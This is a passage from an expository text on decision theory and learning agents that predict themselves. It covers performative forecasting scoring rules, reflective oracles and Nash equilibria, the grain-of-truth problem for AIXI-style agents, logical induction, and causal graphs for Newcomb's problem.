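But the forecaster can now influence the decision by lying about an action so that the decision maker rejects it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds 50% of the time, another succeeds 25% of the time, and a decision maker takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she says the first action succeeds only 20% of the time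 and forecasts the second correctly, the decision maker takes the second. Her expected squared error falls to about 0.19, and her false forecast is not tested because the first action is not taken.

No ordinary scoring rule solves this in general, as Boeken and colleagues prove. They suggest penalising only an estimate of the inaccuracy term and leaving out the unpredictability. Suppose that the same forecast p applies to n similar cases in which people respond in the same way, and that the event happens in a fraction r of them. For squared error the estimate is

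(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, this equals the true inaccuracy for any n of at least 2, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The method works well for a hospital that makes the same forecast for many patients, but it doesn't help with a single election.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) makes forecasters compete. When there are two, each receives her own score minus the other's. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by it. If the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts, then in every equilibrium both forecasters are honest about the best action and the decision maker takes it. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true chances, which is a strong assumption in situations where forecasters are needed.

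### Reflective oracles

A program can respond to a forecast by any rule that can be written down, including abrupt rules that make every forecast wrong. The program `contrary` asks a predictor what `contrary` will do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic predictor gets it wrong. Forecasting the probability that a program returns 1 does not help if the program can read the exact figure, because it can return 1 if the figure is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

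Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by restricting the questions and allowing random answers. Their oracle O is an imaginary device that takes a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and may itself consult O. The question is, roughly, whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. O is *reflective* if two conditions hold for every such p and every M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

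- If Pr(M returns 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1.
- If Pr(M returns 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Its answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated. A program can narrow down another program's probabilities to any precision by asking about one threshold after another.

Consider the program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

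```
def opposite():
    return 1 - oracle(opposite, 0.5)
```

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. The program then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

1. If 1 − x is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1. But then 1 − x is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − x is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0. But then 1 − x is 1, also a contradiction.
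3. If 1 − x is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer as it likes, and x = 0.5 is consistent.

So the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, and the program returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the program queries a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, and the program returns 1 with probability 0.3. The program's probability of returning 1 always equals the threshold it queries, where the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

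### Why such an oracle exists

One program is easy to satisfy, but the oracle has to be right about all programs at once, including those that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Write down a table with two kinds of entry. For each question (M, p) it has a probability that the oracle answers 1, and for each program M it has a value, meant to be the probability that M returns 1.
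2. Correct the entries for questions. The new entry for (M, p) is 1 if M's old value is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
3. Correct the values by following each program for one step, and treating what remains of it as another program in the table. If the program halts, its new value is its output. If it tosses a coin, the new value is the average of the values of the two programs it might become. If it consults the oracle, it is the average weighted by the old entry for that question.
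4. Find a table that counts as a correction of itself. Its entries for questions describe a reflective oracle.

The fourth step needs a stronger theorem than Brouwer's, because the second step jumps from 0 to 1 as M's value passes p. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many variables, allows each table to have a whole set of corrections. Each set must be non-empty and contain every mixture of its members. Also, if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be a correction of the limit of the tables. Letting the second step give any number from 0 to 1 when M's value equals p meets these requirements. For the event that happens only if the forecast is below 0.5, this amounts to joining the two parts of the curve with a vertical line at 0.5, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

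The proof also covers programs that may never halt. If M is such a program, its value lies between the probability that M returns 1 and the probability that it does not return 0, and the oracle answers as if this value were M's probability of returning 1. Kusum (2026) adopts this version of the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

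In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. Game theorists usually take the players and their ability to randomise as given. Fallenstein and colleagues instead treat each player as a program inside a world program, and derive the equilibrium from the oracle.

In their example, matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would halt.

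With an oracle, each player follows CDT. It considers what would happen if its own output were heads or tails, leaving the other program as it is. Let u(heads) and u(tails) be the resulting expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper program returns 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1)/2

which is above one half exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Each player's helper refers to the other player's program, which refers back to its own helper, but there is no regress because each player asks a single question and runs nothing.

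Let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads and y the probability that the second does. Heads is worth y to the first player and tails 1 − y, so the first helper returns 1 with probability y. Heads is worth 1 − x to the second player and tails x, so the second helper returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, so y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails and the second always heads, so y would be 1. Only y = 1/2 is consistent, and similar reasoning gives x = 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails.

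Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two acts each, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the two conditions for the questions they ask. The method extends to more acts. Conversely, if a finite list of questions concerns programs that ask only questions on that list, and the number they ask is limited, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers. Any algorithm for finding equilibria will then find these answers.

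In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, these players defect against their copies even though the oracle predicts both correctly. Each player changes only its own call when it compares the acts, and defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does. Once the payoffs are divided by 11 to fit the scale, the helper for cooperating returns 1 with probability 5/11. That is below one half, so the oracle always answers 0 and the player defects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with agents that treat their own acts as evidence about similar agents, and these agents can cooperate.

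### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even one that tosses coins. If one could, a second program could work through the first program's possible coin tosses, estimate how likely the first is to answer 1 to a question about the second, and then do the opposite, as `contrary` does.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probabilities. The program cannot in general compute how close its current estimate is, so the result does not provide a usable predictor.

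The definition also allows more than one reflective oracle. The counterpart of f(p) = p is a program that returns whatever the oracle answers about it at a threshold of 0.5. The oracle can consistently answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. In games, different oracles can produce different equilibria. In the earlier game, where two players do best if both choose a and less well if both choose b, one reflective oracle makes both choose a, another makes both choose b, and a third makes them mix the two, which is the worst of the three equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it, so the theory leaves unsolved game theory's old problem of explaining why players should arrive at one equilibrium and not another.

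Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. This is a strong assumption for players who have never met. A reflective oracle is guaranteed to be right only about programs that consult that same oracle, so players with different oracles could not rely on either oracle to predict each other.

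## Learning in a world that contains the learner

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other and arrive at an equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. The condition is hard to meet when all the players are Bayesian learners, because each player's strategy depends on what that player expects the others to do.

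### Why the true world needs positive probability

A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight. It forecasts with their weighted average, or *mixture*, and after each observation it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that observation a high probability. Let w be the prior weight of the true world μ. For every sequence x of observations,

mixture(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

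because w × μ(x) is one of the terms in the average and none of the others is negative. Suppose that w is 1/1000 and that μ is deterministic, so it gives probability 1 to everything that happens. The mixture can then give the next observation a probability of one half or less at most nine times, since ten such forecasts would bring its total down to 1/1024.

If a learner gives the true world zero weight, no evidence can raise that weight, and the learner may never improve. For example, a learner might give equal weight to the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, when the coin actually alternates, starting with heads. After the first heads, the learner gives another heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but the coin lands tails. The weights are then equal again, so the learner repeats the mistake every two tosses for ever.

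In a small enough game, a list of hypotheses can include the learners themselves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies does best by using one of them too. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards. But if tit for tat is added to the list, the Bayesian's best strategy is no longer on it.

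Adding the missing reply to one player's list does not help because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the longer list changes that player's mixture and so her best reply, which may be missing from the other player's list. Extending the other player's list then changes his best reply. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to mixtures over itself, which is a fixed point of this process.

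If a learner predicts with a mixture that gives every computable world a positive weight, no computable world can contain that learner, because the mixture is not computable. The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's forecasts. A second program could then run the first and always output whichever bit the mixture gives the lower probability. This second program is a deterministic, computable world, so it has positive weight in the mixture. The mixture can therefore give its output a probability of one half or less only finitely many times. But it does so at every step, which is a contradiction.

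### AIXI and its line between agent and world

Marcus Hutter's *AIXI*, which he introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an ideal learning agent, and it has this problem. At each step AIXI chooses an action a, and the environment returns a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis ν is a program that takes the history h and the action a and gives probabilities for e. AIXI forecasts with

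ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a), summed over every hypothesis ν

and plans the actions that maximize expected future reward. The prior weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simple worlds get more weight. Ray Solomonoff had earlier proposed this kind of prior for pure prediction.

AIXI treats its actions only as inputs to its hypotheses about the environment. It revises the weights of these hypotheses when it receives a percept, not when it acts, so it is separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. Treating actions as inputs makes the consequences of untried actions easy to define, because every hypothesis gives a percept for every action, but it also means that no hypothesis describes AIXI itself.

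This matters mainly when the world contains something else like AIXI, because Hutter's list cannot describe an environment that contains a second AIXI or a predictor that runs one. Solomonoff's programs may get stuck and produce no more output, and a program can approximate from below the total probability that the mixture gives to a sequence, so the mixture belongs to its own class in this weak sense. But AIXI needs accurate forecasts of the next percept to plan, and no program in the class can do that planning. Kusum notes that an ordinary, deterministic oracle only moves the problem up a level, because programs that use the oracle still cannot compute the best predictor for their own class.

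### A class of programs that contains its own mixture

Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, avoid this ascent. The repair by Leike and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Take as hypotheses all programs that can toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle O.
2. Use O to complete the programs that sometimes fail to halt. O answers as if such a program always returned 1 or 0, so every program on the list yields a proper probability for each percept.
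3. Write a program Q that computes the mixture. To update the weights, Q has to divide by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. Q can obtain its own text and ask O for this figure. There is no regress, because Q never runs itself and asks only about a shorter history. Q is a program that consults O, so it is on the list.
4. Write a program that plans with Q. It compares actions by the same method as the players in matching pennies. The planner is also a program that consults O.
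5. A world that contains several such planners is then on the list too, and each planner gives it a positive weight.

This solves the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of worlds, including every computable one. An agent of this kind can learn about any world if a program with the help of O could compute everything in it, including other learners.

Leike and colleagues also give a program that approaches such an oracle in the limit. At stage k, it has provisional answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. It then looks for more precise answers to k + 1 questions that pass the same check, and goes back a stage if there are none. Each stage has finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle. A reflective oracle therefore cannot determine which programs halt.

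### Learning to play near equilibrium

A grain of truth ensures that a learner's forecasts of what it will actually see become accurate, but the learner may still act badly because it can be wrong about actions it never takes. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with repeated matching pennies, where neither player knows the rules at first. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Each player starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine will bring a reward of zero for ever, so keeping to the routine is its best plan, and it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief.

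The main theorem therefore concerns agents that explore by *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a long stretch, and then draws again. If every agent does this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the game, or even that other agents exist.

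The theorem does not guarantee that the agents reach a good outcome together. *Always defect* is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers may end up playing it, depending on their priors and on chance. The agents may also respond badly in situations that never arise, since they cannot learn about them.

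Wyeth and colleagues give the missing proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, a repeated game with known payoffs in which players see each other's actions. Each player models each opponent as a mixture over all strategies that consult O, and plays a best response to these models. With probability 1, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate equilibrium, and no player has to know that the others are Bayesian. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues show that suitable strategies are limit-computable, and their theorem covers every computable game.

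Earlier results had suggested that nothing of this kind was possible. In matching pennies the only equilibrium is to randomise, but a Bayesian has a reason to randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young proved that after small random changes to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle determines how programs that fail to halt are completed, which gives it enough influence over the mixture to make the values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the result depend on a delicate property of an oracle that all the players share. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle, and think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself.

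### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a second mixture, over policies, to forecast its own later actions. Instead of planning every future step, it chooses the action that looks best if it then behaves as forecast. For the forecasts to become accurate, the policy mixture must include Self-AIXI's own policy, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles make this possible. But Self-AIXI keeps its two mixtures separate, using its actions to learn about itself and its percepts to learn about the world.

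Meulemans and colleagues remove the division between agent and environment. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on both, so if it sees itself cooperate, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates, and those universes may also differ in other ways.

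To see the effect, take one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, against a player who is probably a copy. Suppose that the agent considers four universes:

| Universe | Prior weight |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 |
| Both defect | 0.45 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.05 |

Within each universe, neither player's act influences the other's. But if the agent conditions on cooperating, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and if it conditions on defecting, that probability is 0.1. Cooperating then has an expected value of 9 and defecting 2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that learns nothing from its own act assigns a probability of 0.5 to the other player cooperating in both cases. Cooperating then has an expected value of 5 and defecting 6, so this agent defects.

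Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between a policy π and an environment ν by comparing the weight of the universe that combines them with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

S = log( w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) )

S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, for each of the matching universes in the table and about −2.3 bits for each of the others. The average over all four, weighted by probability, is 0.53 bits. If S is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

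Such a connection could come from a prior in favour of simple universes, which Meulemans and colleagues prove always makes the average positive. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. This is a good reason to expect some connection, but not necessarily a strong one. There are vastly more unrelated programs than copies, so the agent need not start out expecting a copy. With these payoffs, it cooperates only if it thinks the chance of a match is above Lewis's threshold of 0.55.

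The theory also makes the truth depend on the learner. In ordinary learning, the environment is the same whatever prior the learner starts with. Here the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so a different prior can produce a different truth to learn. An agent that predicts its own actions may therefore still have no hypothesis that matches the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues mention *joint AIXI*, which uses Solomonoff's original mixture to predict actions and percepts together. Its own behaviour lies outside its class of hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth.

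Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that do meet the condition. One extends reflective oracles to whole universes. The other, the *reflective universal inductor*, is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use it to make their own predictions. They prove that such a predictor exists, which is not obvious, because a program with access to the predictor could be written to make the predictor's output false. The predictor's hypotheses include every computable universe, so by the diagonal argument above no ordinary program can compute it.

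If such agents play each other repeatedly and their beliefs have a grain of truth, their forecasts become accurate and their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others', and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this equilibrium allows copies of an agent to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under further conditions, play approaches an equilibrium in which the agents' beliefs about their similarity to each other are also correct. If the agents don't know the rewards in advance, the guarantee is weaker, and a false belief about an untried action can persist, as it did in matching pennies.

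The agents cooperate because Meulemans and colleagues have them follow EDT. They justify this choice by saying that EDT opens up ways to cooperate and suits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a two-boxer. The learning theory would work equally well with CDT, but the agent would then ignore what its act indicates about the universe.

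EDT also has its old difficulty with acts that the agent is nearly certain not to perform. Meulemans and colleagues keep the probability of every act above zero by including, for example, a universe in which everything happens at random. Suppose that two agents have cooperated for a long time and one round remains. One of them gives 99.9% of its weight to universes in which both cooperate. Its estimate of the value of defecting depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.2 in the universes where the agent defects, defecting is worth 3 and the agent cooperates. If the players slip independently in those universes, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.99, defecting is worth 10.9 and the agent defects. Years of accurate forecasts may do little to decide between these two cases, because the agent has hardly ever seen itself defect.

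### Worlds the learner can predict only in part

A world may be partly regular and partly controlled by someone who reacts to the learner's forecasts. In a simple example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the others. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail here. The adversary can use the predictor's forecasts to choose bits that keep its forecasts of the repeated bits uncertain at infinitely many points.

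Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle learns the rule. The proof uses the fact that the mixture belongs to its own class. It compares the predictor with a second forecaster, which makes the correct forecast wherever the rule applies and the predictor's own forecast everywhere else. This second forecaster is a program that queries O, so it is a hypothesis with a positive weight, and the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than it. The adversary's bits don't affect the comparison because both forecasters make the same forecasts for them.

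The general theorem covers any computable rule that restricts the probability of the next bit to an interval, which may be as wide as 0 to 1 where the rule has nothing to say. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast at step t and the permitted interval. For any source that obeys the rule,

expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2 / 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 100, the right-hand side would be about 34.7, so one would expect fewer than 3,500 forecasts to miss the interval by more than 0.1, over an infinite sequence.

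Another of Kusum's theorems holds for every sequence, including those that no program could produce even with the oracle's help. Suppose a computable rule gives each forecast a weight from 0 to 1, according to its value. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts goes to zero. The theorem therefore covers an adversary who reads each exact forecast and makes the next bit 1 if the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. One possible rule gives forecasts below 0.4 a weight of 1, and the weight then falls steadily to 0 at 0.45. Wherever the weight is positive, the outcome is 1 and the forecast is too low by more than 0.55, so the average difference cannot go to zero. The total weight must therefore be finite, so only finitely many forecasts are below 0.4. The same reasoning applies to every other threshold on either side of one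 half, so the forecasts approach one half and the predictor stops making confident errors, although it never learns which bit will come.

Finally, Kusum asks whether one could recover every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts alone. One can if the predictor is specially built to store each probability p that a hypothesis assigns as a forecast of 1/3 + p/3, at a point in a sequence that begins with some number of 1s and then a 0. Any single sequence passes through at most one of these points, so the predictor loses almost no accuracy. Kusum leaves open whether one could also recover the hypotheses from the standard predictor. These results all concern forecasting by an idealised predictor that ordinary programs can at best approach in the limit, and they do not address how an agent should act on the forecasts.

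### Logical induction

An ordinary program can also learn about itself if it gives up some accuracy. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will return. The program is not logically omniscient, so it may assign a probability of 0.1 to a distant digit of π being 7 and revise this once it has a proof.

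The method resembles a stock market. Each day the program, or *logical inductor*, sets prices from 0 to 1 for some sentences, while a separate process adds to a list of proved theorems. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling. A program must be able to compute the trader's trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n, and the amounts traded must vary continuously with the prices. On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value for each way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market.

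To meet the criterion, the inductor simulates more and more traders, each on a budget, and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades are continuous in the prices, and a search finds close enough approximations. As a result, the inductor's prices often reflect a pattern long before it has proofs. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one for each day, then the price that each theorem has on its own day approaches 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs are far too long to have been found by then.

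The inductor is a program, so the sentences it prices include some about its own prices. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price is 0.7, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 0.3 per share; if it is 0.9, χₙ is false and a seller gains 0.9 per share. If the price stayed away from 0.8 on either side, some trader would make unlimited profits, so the price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.8.

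A trader whose trades vary continuously with the price cannot sell only at exactly 0.8, where χₙ is false and a sale is sure to profit. It must also sell at prices just below 0.8, where χₙ is true and each sale loses about 0.2. Selling every day breaks even if the price is just below 0.8 on about 80% of days. A logical inductor's average error on such a series repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. As Kusum observes, the error need not stay near zero unless the inductor gets feedback in time, whereas the reflective predictor sees each outcome before its next forecast. A reflective oracle would randomise its answer to a question of this kind, while the inductor deterministically sets prices that fall on one side of 0.8 or the other in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit.

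A logical inductor can therefore form reasonable expectations, without an oracle, about programs that contain it, predict it or try to contradict it. But it is much too slow to be useful, because it has to search for prices against a growing list of traders. No program can calculate in general how close today's price is to its final value.

Logical induction doesn't settle how to choose either. An agent could use the inductor's prices to estimate what each act would bring, dividing the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" by the price of "the agent takes the ten". If the agent always takes the five, both prices go to zero, and the criterion barely constrains their ratio. A trader can then bet that taking the ten would bring nothing, with the bet called off if the agent doesn't take it. Because the agent never does, the trader gets the stake back every day and never loses.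 The market's prices may keep reflecting that bet, and the agent may keep taking the five. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to get sensible answers about acts that the agent provably will not perform.

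## Placing a decision and its prediction in a causal graph

Logical inductors have trouble with acts that the agent never performs, because calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of the act. A causal graph avoids this division. To predict an act's effects, the agent sets the act's variable to a value and recalculates everything downstream, which works even if the act has probability zero. But someone has to draw the right graph first, and it is not obvious which graph is right for Newcomb's problem.

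### Why three variables are not enough

The simplest network for Newcomb's problem has three variables: the act A, the prediction P and the payoff U. A and P both affect the payoff, so each has an arrow to U. The act and the prediction are also correlated, so the network needs an arrow between them.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the arrow between the act A and the prediction P cannot be causal in either direction. An arrow from A to P would mean that changing the act changes a prediction already made. An arrow from P to A would mean that changing the prediction changes the act, but if someone secretly altered the predictor's notes, the agent would still choose the same boxes. Leaving out the arrow does not work either, because the prediction would then be independent of the act, contrary to the predictor's track record. An ordinary Bayesian network can use either arrow because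 it only has to reproduce the probabilities.

The network is missing a common cause. Causal networks assume that whatever they leave out affects each variable independently, which is part of the *Markov condition*. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates this assumption with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place a colleague rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. A graph with only the two local dice and the two sums treats the sums as independent. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. The graph has to include the original die as a cause of both sums. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause usually added is the agent's predisposition.

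### Two answers from two networks

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, try to resolve the problem without mentioning causes. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers assume different networks. With only an act and a prediction, there are two ways to write the joint probability:

Pr(A, P) = Pr(P | A) × Pr(A)

Pr(A, P) = Pr(A | P) × Pr(P)

One-boxers and two-boxers each give the correct answer for the network they use. One-boxers use the first equation, where the predictor controls Pr(P | A), her accuracy for each act, and the player controls Pr(A). He does best by taking one box with probability 1. Two-boxers use the second equation, where the predictor controls Pr(P) and the player controls Pr(A | P), which has to be the same for both predictions because he doesn't know which one she made. In that case he does best by taking both boxes with probability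 1.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the player and the predictor cannot have all these powers at once. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability α whichever act the player chooses, and that he takes both boxes with probability z. The joint probabilities are then:

| | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected both | αz | (1 − α)(1 − z) |
| Predictor expected one | (1 − α)z | α(1 − z) |

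If the act is independent of the prediction, the ratio of the left column to the right must be the same in both rows. Unless z is 0 or 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², so α = 1/2 and the predictor is no better than chance. With α = 0.99 and z = 0.5, the player takes both boxes 99% of the time when the predictor expected it and 1% of the time when she didn't. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which network applies, and that the predictor's accuracy hardly matters.

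The proof is correct, but it is not a good objection to CDT. Two-boxers who include a predisposition in their graph agree that acts and predictions are correlated in the predictor's record. They claim independence only for an act that someone sets from outside, and a single causal network can contain both the correlation and this independence without contradiction. Wolpert and Benford also note that their analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the act, even if the predictor watches the player choose. But in that case CDT would recommend taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to supply the million. Their analysis therefore leaves out whether the act causes the prediction, which two-boxers consider decisive.

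### Mechanism nodes

"Predisposition" is a vague name for the common cause. MacDermott and colleagues replace it with *mechanism nodes*. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, whose value is the rule that determines the variable's probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism node for the act is the agent's decision rule, R. The mechanism node for the prediction is the predictor's method of forecasting this agent, and it depends on R because she has studied the agent. Newcomb's problem then has two paths from the rule to the payoff:

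R → A → U

R → predictor's method → P → U

Setting the act A removes the arrow from R to A and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas setting R changes both the act and the prediction.

The graph allows at least three ways to calculate an expected payoff. With E for expected value and O for what the agent has observed, they are:

Conditioning on the act: E[U | A = a, O = o]

Intervening on the act: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

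Intervening on the decision rule: E[U | do(R = r)]

EDT uses the first formula and CDT the second. An agent that uses the third is updateless, because that formula doesn't condition on the observation. In Newcomb's problem, the third formula gives the same figures as EDT, but by calculating the effects of the rule instead of treating the act as evidence.

The formulas also require different kinds of data. EDT's formula requires only observations of what similar agents see, do and receive. CDT's formula would in principle require an experiment that assigns acts to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. The third formula would require an experiment that assigns whole decision rules at random, early enough for the predictor to take them into account.

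### Transparent Newcomb

The difference between choosing an act and choosing a rule is clearest when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only one box after seeing the million. The graph gains an arrow from P to A, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before acting.

Suppose that the agent sees the million. EDT and CDT both condition on this, compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and take both boxes. To evaluate the rules instead, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. The expected winnings are

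one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

both boxes on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that chooses its rule this way takes one box and usually finds the million. Followers of EDT and CDT usually find the second box empty. They can do the same calculation, and given the chance beforehand, they would bind themselves to take one box on seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. MacAskill's objection to taking the box with the bomb also applies here, because an agent that can see the million knows that leaving the other box costs it $1,000.

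To get the higher winnings, the agent must choose a rule without conditioning on what it sees. If it conditions on the million being there when it evaluates rules, the prediction cannot vary with the rule, and taking both boxes looks better again.

If the predictor forecasts the act itself, instead of what the agent would do upon seeing the million, P depends on A, and A depends on P because the agent looks into the box. The graph has a cycle, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Redrawing the graph would not help, because some decision rules contradict the problem's description. Neal's participant, for example, one-boxes only after seeing that the box is empty, so the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0 instead of 0.99. No joint distribution fits both this agent and the predictor's stated accuracy.

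MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose that an accurate prediction (P) should depend on the agent's decision rule (R) and never directly on the act (A). The arrows then run from R to P and from both to A, without a cycle, and any rule is compatible with any degree of accuracy. An older solution was to forbid agents from following the troublesome rules. The new principle is better because it restricts only the predictor. However, it excludes predictors who forecast the act itself and reveal the forecast. Models with cyclic equations can describe such predictors, but the equations may have no solution or several.

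### Two graphs for the dilemma between copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, choosing a rule instead of an act does not by itself change CDT's answer. MacDermott and colleagues draw the dilemma in two ways. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause:

agent's rule ← source code → copy's rule

Each rule then determines one player's act. Setting the agent's rule changes what runs on the agent's own machine but does not affect the copy. Defecting is still worth 1 more than cooperating, so the agent defects.

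In the other graph, the node at the top stands for the output of the algorithm wherever anything runs it:

agent's act ← output of the algorithm → copy's act

Setting this *logical node* changes both acts, so cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 1.

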